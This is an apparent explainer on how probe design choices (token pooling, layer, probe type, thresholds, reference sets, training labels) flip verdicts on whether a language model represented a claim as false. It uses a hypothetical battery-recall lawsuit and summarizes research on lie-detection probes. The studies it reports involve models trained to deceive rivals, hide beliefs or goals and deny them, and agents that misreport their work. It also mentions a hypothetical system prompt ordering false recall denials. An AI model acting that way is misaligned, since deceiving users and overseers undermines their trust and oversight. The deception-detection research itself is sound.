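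- Softmax: a weighted average in which token t has a weight proportional to e^(s_t/φ). A small φ brings the result close to the maximum, and a large φ brings it close to the mean.

Now suppose that "recalled" scores +6 and the other 199 tokens score −0.5 each. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general.

| Rule | Pooled score | After the sigmoid | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
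| Last token of the reply | −0.50 | 0.38 | Represented as true |
| Mean over the reply | −0.47 | 0.39 | Represented as true |
| Best window of 20 tokens | −0.18 | 0.46 | Represented as true |
| Best window of 10 tokens | +0.15 | 0.54 | Represented as false |
| Mean over the seven-token sentence | +0.43 | 0.61 | Represented as false |
| Softmax with φ = 1 | +4.50 | 0.99 | Represented as false |
| Maximum | +6.00 | 0.998 | Represented as false |

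The score at "recalled" alone corresponds to a probability of 0.998 that the model represents the claim as false. Including it in the mean over the reply raises the probability only from 0.38 to 0.39. The score would have to exceed 99.5 to raise the mean score above zero. The company's expert could therefore average over the whole response, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do with their deception probes, and report a favourable verdict from a respectable method.

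The customer's expert would prefer the maximum, which has the opposite weakness. If each token of a truthful reply had an independent 1% chance of a stray high score, the maximum would raise a false alarm on about 7% of seven-token sentences and about 87% of 200-token replies. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figures would differ, but longer replies still have more tokens that could cause a false alarm.

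Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they report that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long harmless text. One replacement takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions, so that averaging doesn't hide a short harmful passage. Another takes the highest-scoring window of ten tokens.

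No pooling rule is best in every case. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, mean pooling did slightly worse than the last token on truthfulness but slightly (not significantly) better on the sentiment of reviews, perhaps because sentiment runs through a whole review. Ying and colleagues chose averaging after a search, but they had first used averaged tokens to narrow that search to five layers, which favored averaging. They compared the rules on only one model and used the best one for the others.

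The choice of tokens may affect average performance much less than it affects individual verdicts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), it explained only 0.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance. To justify a rule for choosing tokens in the battery reply, an expert would have to test that rule on labelled claims in replies of similar length.

### Who marks the claim

Reading only the claim avoids the dilution but requires deciding where the claim begins and ends. Orgad and colleagues used simple rules when the possible answers formed a short list. For open questions, they searched the reply for the known correct answer. If that failed, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, allowing up to five attempts. They discarded questions that yielded no valid answer. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, models successfully extracted the answers from their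 own replies 95% to 99% of the time.

Trivia answers are usually names, which makes them easy to find. In "This battery has not been recalled", several words fit the definition of an exact answer token, because deleting "not" or replacing "recalled" with "repainted" would change whether the sentence is correct. The best choice may depend on the customer's question. The word "not" nearly settles the answer to "Has this battery been recalled?", but if the customer asked "Is this battery safe?", the activation at "not" comes before any mention of a recall.

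Where the marked text starts and ends can change whether the claim is true. Suppose the assistant wrote, "According to our records, this battery has not been recalled." The customer's expert marks the last six words and the full stop. The company's expert marks the whole sentence, which could be true even if the battery had been recalled, because the records could be out of date.

Software, rather than an expert, could mark where each item begins and ends. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to predict whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same item and a second to predict whether the item is made up. But this adds another classifier, with its own training data and threshold.

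Marked spans also tend to be too wide. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) gives the example "born in 2002", where perhaps only the token "02" is wrong. Its training method therefore rewards the probe if at least one token in a false span scores high, and requires every token in a true span to score low. At test time, a span's score is the maximum over its tokens.

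### Adding a question at the end

A researcher can append a question about a claim and read the activation there, which avoids having to locate the claim in the text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested this on two models with about 8 billion parameters. Last-token probes trained on plain statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but very poorly when further conversation followed it. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to consider truth and lies in the conversation greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from making all the texts end alike.

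This would suit a long chat, but the method is hard to apply to a single disputed conversation because it centres the activations by subtracting the average for each topic and format, and one conversation doesn't provide that average. The conversations in the study were also written in advance, not generated by the models.

The added question is also a problem because it was not in the original conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on a model's first answer, froze it and tracked its reading after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept. A reading taken after an added question may therefore describe the model's state after that question, while the lawsuit concerns its state when it produced the sentence.

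### Counting from the end

Chat software wraps each message in a template, which adds tokens that users never see, such as markers for the start and end of a turn. Analysts often specify a position by counting backwards, and "the third token from the end" of the battery sentence then depends on the template:

- With no template, it is "been".
- With a template that adds one end-of-turn marker, it is "recalled".
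- With an end-of-turn marker and a line break, it is the full stop.
- If the software also opens the next turn, it may be a marker or the name of the next speaker.

Shifting the read position by one token can change a probe's AUROC substantially. For Mistral-7B on Winobias, moving from the last token to the one before raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.84. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the same shift raised it only from 0.82 to 0.85.

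The punctuation mark may matter less than the text around it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* changed the final token of a prompt from a colon to a full stop and found that the truth directions stayed very similar, especially in later layers. Removing the cue word "Answer" changed them more. An expert can make clear which token's activation the probe read by giving the position as "the last token of the word 'recalled'" and attaching the full list of tokens, including the template's.

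## Which type of probe is used and where the threshold is set

Once the layer and token position are chosen, the type of probe determines the battery sentence's score, and the threshold turns that score into a verdict. Two probes can rank true and false statements about equally well and still give opposite verdicts on the same sentence because their thresholds are set at different points.

### How the main types score an activation

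The table shows the score, before the sigmoid, that each type of probe computes from an activation h. The last column gives the number of parameters each probe has to learn when h contains 2,560 numbers, as in Gemma 3 4B.

| Type | Score | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | w·h + b | 2,561 |
| Difference of means | (μ_true − μ_false)·h | 2,560, found by averaging |
| Truth and polarity | a₁(t_G·h) + a₂(t_P·h) + b | Two directions and three more numbers |
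| Polynomial | w·h + h·(Wh) + b | Up to about 3.3 million |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | v·g(Ah + c) + b | About 2.6 million |
| Contrast-consistent search | w·h + b, learned without labels | 2,561 |

**Difference of means** uses the difference between the two group averages as its weights. Marks and Tegmark introduced it as "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and argued that it identifies truth directions better than other linear methods.

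It can disagree with logistic regression because it ignores how noisy each number is. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which average (1, 2) for true statements and (−1, −2) for false ones. The difference of means gives the weights (2, 4). But suppose the first number has a variance of 0.5 within each group and the second a variance of 8. If both numbers follow bell curves and vary independently, logistic regression will end up close to the difference divided by the variance, which is (4, 0.5). For a disputed sentence with the activation (−1, 1.5), the scores are:

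- Difference of means: 2 × (−1) + 4 × 1.5 = +4, or "represented as true".
- Logistic regression: 4 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.5 = −3.25, or "represented as false".

**The truth-and-polarity probe** classifies an activation by its positions along Bürger and colleagues' two directions, so that negation is less likely to mislead it.

**A polynomial probe** also multiplies pairs of numbers in the activation, with the matrix W holding a weight for each pair. It can therefore detect signals that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose one number is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. A second number is +1 for true affirmative and false negated sentences, and −1 for the rest. No weighted sum of the two separates true from false, but their product is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones.

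**A neural-network probe** computes many weighted sums (Ah + c), sets the negative ones to zero (the function g) and combines the results. Azaria and Mitchell's early truth probe worked this way.

**Contrast-consistent search** needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The analyst runs each question through the model twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and the probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training looks for weights that minimize

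(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when they are not both near 0.5. The formula does not determine which end of the scale means "true". The loss is 0.01 when p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.1, and it is the same when the two values are swapped. The analyst has to determine the direction in some other way, and the direction decides the verdict on a single disputed sentence.

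Support vector machines are another linear option. They use the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups, and output a distance from it instead of a probability. Bao and colleagues convert these distances to probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid to them using labelled data, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the converted scale also depends on those data.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

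A flexible probe can fit patterns in its training statements that are unrelated to anything the language model represents about truth. For example, if most of the kettles in the training data had been recalled, a neural-network probe might learn to recognize kettles instead of truth.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared the accuracy of probes on a real task and a control task. In the real task, the probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word with its part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same in every context, so a probe could do well only by memorizing which word had which label. They call the difference between the real accuracy and the control accuracy the probe's selectivity.

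| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). Shrinking the network reliably helped against overfitting, but dropout, the most popular remedy, did not.

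Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). An expert could therefore justify either layer by choosing the measure on which it scores higher.

Control tasks are harder to design for truth probes. Belinkov points out that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. If an analyst gave every statement its own random label, every probe would score about 50% on statements it had not seen, so comparing scores on the control task would not measure memorization.

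The random labels have to be attached to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) attaches them to positions in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from that reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. At the main layers, all 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. In the battery case, an expert could attach random labels to products, labeling every statement about kettles "true" and every statement about lamps "false". If the probe learned these labels as easily as the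 real ones, its accuracy on the real ones would be weak evidence about the model.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That small gap would make the method the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution, since the activations may contain the information needed to solve the control task.

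Voita and Titov prefer to measure a probe's accuracy and complexity together. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), they estimate the length of the shortest message that could convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer if the probe takes more effort to learn, even if it makes few errors. Pimentel and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain.

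Experts can cite published support for either a linear probe or a neural network. For a disputed sentence, the linear probe has a practical advantage because it has fewer settings to adjust. With a neural network, experts must also choose the number of hidden units, the number of layers and the length of training, and each choice could change the verdict.

### Seven methods on four sets of lies

More flexible probes might still be worth the risk if they detected lies much better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai expected them to, and tested this in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on honest and deceptive replies and applied them to Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths, 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The test lies came from *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection by Kretschmar and colleagues. They used four of its sets:

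- **Convincing game:** the model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Gender secret:** a model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it.
- **Harm-pressure choice:** the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question on a dangerous subject, although it gives the right one in harmless contexts.
- **Harm-pressure report:** the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

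The grid includes three methods that are not in the table of types above. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear classifier, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats. The follow-up probe reads the activation after an added question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The "ceiling" probe also uses the follow-up question, but trains on half of each test set and is scored on the other half.

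Each cell below gives the AUROC at the shallow depth and then at the deep one, with lies as the positive class.

| Method | Harm-pressure choice | Convincing game | Gender secret | Harm-pressure report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.14, 0.13 |
| Difference of means | 0.62, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.14, 0.19 |
| Truth and polarity | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.41, 0.61 | 0.14, 0.15 |
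| Polynomial | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.16, 0.12 |
| Null-space projection | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.74, 0.82 | 0.41, 0.55 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Follow-up question | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.42, 0.12 |
| Ceiling | 0.75, 0.82 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.95 |

On the harm-pressure choices, depth matters much more than the type of probe. Across layers, logistic regression falls from 0.64 to 0.31, from a weak detector to an inverted one, and difference of means falls almost identically. In the convincing game, the type of probe matters a great deal. At the deep layer, logistic regression scores 0.84 and difference of means 0.44. Both are standard linear methods, yet switching from the first to the second replaces a fairly good detector with one slightly worse than guessing.

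The results did not justify the polynomial probe's extra flexibility. It beat logistic regression in only three of the eight comparisons, one of them by just 0.02. The truth-and-polarity probe scored slightly higher on the gender secret at the deep layer (0.61 against 0.56). The study used one model for this grid and did not test exhaustively for statistical significance, so small gaps like these are weak evidence that one probe is better than another.

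On the harm-pressure reports, nearly every method has an AUROC far below 0.5 at both depths, which means it tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. Moustafa and colleagues don't think this is an error, because *Liars' Bench* had reported an AUROC of 0.12 on this set for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The two groups can be separated when the probe trains on the same kind of lie and the model gets a follow-up question, since the ceiling probe reaches 0.94 and 0.95 under those conditions. The failure therefore seems to come from transferring a probe between kinds of lie rather than from a missing signal.

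A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. In Gemma-2-27B, at about two-thirds depth, using these features in place of the ordinary activations barely changed the average AUROC. But on the convincing game, the share of lies caught by difference of means rose from 19% to 66%, while its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.63. Such a large change in the share caught suggests that the scores had moved relative to the threshold.

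### Similar rankings, opposite verdicts

The clearest example of a threshold effect is in the harm-pressure choices at the shallow depth. The table adds each method's recall (the share of lies it flags) at the default cut-off of 0.5.

| Method | AUROC | Recall | Lowest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Null-space projection | 0.64 | 0.96 | 33% |
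| Truth and polarity | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0% |
| Difference of means | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0% |

Logistic regression and difference of means rank lies against honest answers about equally well, each with an AUROC just above 0.6. But logistic regression flags 96% of the lies, while difference of means flags practically none. If the disputed reply were one of these lies, the customer's expert could report the logistic regression result, the company's expert could report the difference of means result, and each could cite a similar AUROC.

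High recall does not make logistic regression the better detector here. The study does not give false-alarm rates for the grid, but the other two figures put a lower limit on them. Let f be the share of honest answers that the probe flags. Every lie above the cut-off forms a correctly ranked pair with every honest answer below it, and these make up 0.96 × (1 − f) of all pairs. AUROC is the share of all pairs ranked correctly, so

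0.96 × (1 − f) ≤ 0.64

and f must be at least 1/3. The probe catches nearly all the lies partly by flagging one honest answer in three, or more.

The missing bias term may explain why difference of means catches none. A cut-off of 0.5 after the sigmoid corresponds to a raw score of zero. Logistic regression learns a bias b that puts zero between the two groups in its training data. The difference-of-means formula in this study has no bias, so all the scores on new texts can fall on the same side of zero. In the convincing game, the difference-of-means probe caught 97% of lies at the shallow depth and 90% at the deep layer, where its AUROC was below 0.5. By the argument above, it must have flagged at least half of the honest answers there too.

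An analyst can add a bias that puts zero midway between the two training averages:

b = −(μ_true − μ_false)·(μ_true + μ_false)/2

This helps when the disputed text resembles the training statements. If the new text shifts all the scores up or down, the midpoint will be wrong again, and so will a bias term learned by logistic regression.

### Fixing the rate of false alarms

An analyst can set the threshold to give a tolerable rate of false alarms instead of accepting 0.5. For a rate of 1%, the analyst scores a set of harmless texts, called the reference set, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

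Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold of their deception probe this way in 2025, using replies from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all the token scores in the Alpaca replies. When Cooney and colleagues set it at the 99th percentile of the reply averages instead, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

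Differences in length could produce such a gap. For example, a reference set might contain 98 replies of 100 tokens each, with every token scoring 0, and two replies of five tokens each, with every token scoring 3. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score above 0, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is 0. But two of the 100 replies average 3, so the 99th percentile of the replies is 3. A disputed reply that averages 1.5 is above the token threshold and below the reply threshold, although both analysts could describe their rule as "1% false alarms on Alpaca".

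Even when calculated correctly, a threshold set on ordinary text can fail on unusual lies. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held it. They tested their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe alongside a new probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?". Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 and a threshold set at 1% on Alpaca. The older probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 and the new one 0.65, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged, and 0.5 is chance. The older probe's scores still helped distinguish lies from honest answers, but applying the threshold lost almost all of that information.

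### Which rate, and on which texts

The analyst also has to decide how many false alarms to allow. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that carry out errands and then report to the user. They replayed the agents' transcripts through another model and trained a probe on its activations to detect false claims in the reports. On 37 transcripts with false claims and 295 without, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. They set three thresholds by the rate of false alarms on neutral turns of the conversation, and the table shows what the probe caught at each.

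| False alarms allowed | Transcripts caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

Thirty of the 37 transcripts get a different verdict at 5% than at 1%. Rates of 1%, 2% and 5% are all common in the literature, so an expert could defend any of them.

The choice of reference set can matter as much as the target false-alarm rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes that flag attempts to get round a model's safety rules. They set the threshold for 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from two collections of real user conversations, the false-alarm rate was between 12% and 26% across four models. With only 200 reference prompts, chance could plausibly have raised the rate to about 9%, but not to 12% or more. One reason for the gap is that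 the probes' training data also included Dolly instructions as harmless examples, so similar instructions got low scores, which lowered the threshold.

A reference set that resembles the disputed text can correct this, but it can also lower detection. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real users' prompts, it flagged about 3% to 5% of further prompts from the same collection, close to the target. However, the average share of attacks caught fell from 95.4% to 70.5% in Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% in another model, Vicuna, because much of the earlier detection had come from a threshold that flagged prompts too readily.

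Hollinsworth and colleagues studied models with hidden goals that the models denied when asked. They set a separate threshold for each model, based on its honest answers about other goals. With 2% false alarms allowed, their probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, and a baseline that used the model's own report caught 39%. With a 60% miss rate, a score below the threshold is weak evidence of honesty.

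Some studies don't set a threshold. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer whether they had lied. The report gives AUROC instead of accuracy, because accuracy depends on a threshold that may be badly placed if the detector's probabilities are poorly calibrated. *Liars' Bench* reports balanced accuracy, which requires a threshold, and found it close to chance in many settings. That result alone doesn't show whether a detector ranked the answers badly or had its threshold in the wrong place. The battery experts need a verdict, so they have to set a threshold.

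### One battery score under six rules

Suppose both experts agree on the layer, the token, the probe and its training data, but use different reference sets. The company's expert collects true replies from shop assistants, and the customer's expert collects ordinary replies on general topics. As with pooling, a high score means "false", and the battery sentence has a raw score of 1.8. All the numbers here are invented.

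Ordinary replies score 0 on average. True shop replies average 0.5, perhaps because talk of defects and refunds pushes the score up, and false shop replies average 2.5. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, so 1% of them lie more than 2.33 × 0.7 = 1.63 above the group's average. The threshold that 1% of replies exceed is therefore 1.63 for ordinary replies and 0.5 + 1.63 = 2.13 for true shop replies.

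| Rule | Threshold | Battery sentence (1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 after the sigmoid | 0.00 | Flagged as false |
| 5% false alarms on ordinary replies | 1.15 | Flagged as false |
| Midpoint between true and false shop replies | 1.50 | Flagged as false |
| 1% false alarms on ordinary replies | 1.63 | Flagged as false |
| 5% false alarms on shop replies | 1.65 | Flagged as false |
| 1% false alarms on shop replies | 2.13 | Not flagged |

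Both experts could truthfully testify that they allowed 1% false alarms and still disagree. The company's expert has the better reference set here because the disputed sentence is a shop reply. Counting how many rules favor each side would be misleading, since five of the six favor the customer but three of those five don't take shop replies into account.

The customer's lawyer could still object to the company's expert describing "not flagged" as "represented as true". A threshold based on false alarms limits how many true statements are called false, but not how many false statements go unflagged. With these numbers, it would miss about 30% of false shop replies.

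### Leaving room for "undecided"

An expert can set two thresholds, one for each kind of error, and report "undecided" for scores between them. With the shop replies above, only 1% of true statements score above 2.13, and only 1% of false ones score below 0.87 (2.5 − 2.33 × 0.7). Scores above 2.13 would mean "represented as false" and scores below 0.87 "represented as true", so a score of 1.8 would be undecided. If the expert accepted a 5% rate for each error, the undecided range would shrink to 1.35–1.65, and a score of 1.8 would mean "represented as false".

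Conformal prediction, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use, achieves something similar without assuming a bell curve. In one simple version, the expert collects 99 true and 99 false statements similar to the disputed one and checks how unusual its score would be in each group:

1. Three of the true statements score 1.8 or higher. Counting the disputed sentence as one more member of the group gives (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 4%.
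2. Sixteen of the false statements score 1.8 or lower, which gives (16 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 17%.
3. The expert drops every label whose percentage is no higher than a chosen error rate.

At an error rate of 5%, only "false" remains. At 1%, both labels remain and the verdict is "undecided". If neither label remained, the sentence would resemble neither group, and the expert should doubt whether the probe applies to it. The method guarantees that it keeps the right label at least 95% (or 99%) of the time, provided that the disputed sentence is the same kind of case as the labelled ones, but nobody can check that guarantee on one sentence alone.

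In a civil case the customer, as claimant, usually has to prove the claim, so a wider "undecided" band tends to help the company. The company's expert therefore has a reason to insist on an error rate of 1%, which widens the band, while the customer's expert has a reason to accept 5%.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe can output 0.5 because the model has too little information about the statement, or because the probe separates true from false poorly. A sigmoid makes the score look like a probability but doesn't calibrate it, so a middle score alone can't show whether the model was unsure or the probe was poor.

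A probe can also make the opposite mistake and give a confident verdict on a statement the model has learned nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", for which no model could have learned an answer. A difference-of-means probe with conformal prediction classified such statements as confidently true or false instead of placing them in the undecided band. If the model had never encountered the battery in training, a probe with only two labels might likewise give a confident verdict on the recall. The "neither" classifier in sAwMIL addresses this problem, but its training data must include examples of statements the model has learned nothing about.

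## What the probe is trained on

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples in its training data. The analyst labels one group "true" and the other "false", but the groups may differ in other ways. A probe that relies on one of these can still pass every test on examples of the same kind.

In an ordinary conversation, the true answer is also the one the assistant is supposed to give. But suppose the battery has been recalled, and the company's system prompt (standing instructions that customers don't see) tells the assistant to assure everyone that nothing has been recalled. Then "This battery has not been recalled" is false, but it is also the prescribed answer. A probe that measures truth should give it a low score, and a probe that measures the prescribed answer should give it a high one. An expert who trained a probe only on ordinary conversations couldn't tell which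 of the two it measures.

### The secret-bit game

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this ambiguity with a game. A prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1). A speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The rules require the true answer for allies and the opposite answer for rivals.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
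| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, and predicts the secret bit. It doesn't predict whether a particular answer is truthful. In the main version of the game, the model replies with a letter, and each trial assigns two random letters to the two values (say, L for 0 and K for 1) so that the letter the model is about to output doesn't reveal the bit.

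Suppose an analyst trains one probe on ally trials to predict the secret bit and another on the same trials to predict the prescribed answer. These two labels are identical in both ally rows of the table, so both training runs receive the same activations and labels, and they produce the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

On rival trials the two columns are opposites, and this fixes a relation between the probe's two AUROCs there:

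AUROC for the secret bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

On rival trials, the AUROCs for the secret bit and the prescribed answer sum to 1, because AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. Suppose the probe gives two rival trials with bit 1 the scores 0.2 and 0.3, and two with bit 0 the scores 0.6 and 0.25. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.3 against 0.25), so the AUROC for the secret bit is 1/4. For the prescribed answer, the positives and negatives swap, so the other three pairs are now ranked correctly and the AUROC is 3/4. A tie counts as half a pair under either label, so the sum is still 1.

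This is arithmetic, so it holds for any model. Jayabahu computed the sum for 751 combinations of set-up and layer and found no deviations beyond rounding error, which confirms that the code works.

An AUROC near 0 for truth is the same result as an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer. Unless the probe measures truth, a very low score isn't a sign that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Ally trials alone can't establish that the probe measures truth.

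### One set of activations, two rankings

Jayabahu's remedy is to train on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label. The secret bit and the prescribed answer then differ on about half the training examples, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer gets those examples wrong.

The main test used Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, further trained with rewards. The model gained 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and lost 2 for a true one. With an ally, it gained 1 point for a true answer and lost 1 for a false one. After training, it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. The table gives AUROCs for the secret bit on held-out rival trials at the final layer. In each row, both probes used the same activations.

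| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Trained on ally trials only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
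| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the secret bit was still easy to read from the activations, but the ally-trained probe ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. In the last two rows, reward training had produced a model that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half its answers were false by chance. The ally-trained probe did not rank those trials backwards. Aliasing leaves open which label a probe measures, so the ally-trained probe can follow either one on rival trials.

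The ally-trained probe also works at some earlier layers. In the reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B of the second row, it ranks rival trials perfectly at layers 10 to 13 of 32, but its ranking is completely inverted at layers 18 to 21 (AUROC 0.000). The halfway layer, 16, lies between these two ranges. In the same base model, negation inverts probes at early layers instead of late ones, so an expert who moved to a later layer to avoid the negation problem could get an inverted ally-trained probe instead.

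### A refitted probe and a frozen one

An analyst who compares several conditions, such as different system prompts, can train a new probe for each condition or train one probe and freeze it. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights fixed and instructing it to deceive rivals. The 15 wordings of the instruction ranged from a hint that the model should consider whether revealing the value was wise to a demand that it lie to every rival without exception.

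Jayabahu trained the frozen probe on ally trials with the default wording and applied it to the other 14 wordings. Its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes refitted to each wording, also on ally trials, had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000. Someone who saw only the refitted results might conclude that certain wordings reverse the model's representation of truth.

For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. But when both were tested on the same rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

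The validation trials were all ally trials, where the secret bit and the prescribed answer agree, so they could not distinguish the two probes. As a simplified example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 if the secret bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the second encodes the prescribed answer in the same way. Probe A has the weights (2, 1) and probe B has the weights (1, 2).

| Trial | Activation | Score from A | Score from B |
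|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit 1 | (1, 1) | +3 | +3 |
| Ally, bit 0 | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 |
| Rival, bit 1 | (1, −1) | +1 | −1 |
| Rival, bit 0 | (−1, 1) | −1 | +1 |

Probes A and B give identical scores on ally trials, so adding more ally trials would not distinguish them. On rival trials, A is always right and B is always wrong. Jayabahu points out that Bürger and colleagues' negation problem has the same structure, with affirmative and negated statements corresponding to ally and rival trials.

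The model's behaviour doesn't explain the refitted results either. Two wordings led the model to deceive rivals equally often, on about 80% of trials, but their refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Among all pairs of wordings with similar deception rates, the median difference in AUROC was 0.335 for refitted probes and 0.025 for frozen ones.

In the battery case, the customer's expert might use a frozen probe trained on public data, while the company's expert refits one to honest replies given under the company's own system prompt. The experts could reach opposite verdicts even if both report perfect validation. Refitting seems more careful because it matches the conditions of the disputed conversation, but to find out which probe to trust, they would need labelled replies where the true answer differs from the one the system prompt favours.

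Freezing can also be the worse choice. In another version of the game, the prompt doesn't state the bit, and the model has to work it out. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Jayabahu froze a probe trained on both allies and rivals in the stated-bit game and applied it to this version in the reward-trained Gemma model. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new version reached 1.000 by layer 24. The model deceived on fewer than a quarter of these rival trials, so the case isn't a close match for the main experiment. Still, it shows that an expert can't defend a probe just by saying it was frozen.

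### How much the game can prove

Weaknesses in the experiments affect the claim that training on both kinds of trial recovers "the truth", but not the argument about identical labels, which doesn't depend on experiments.

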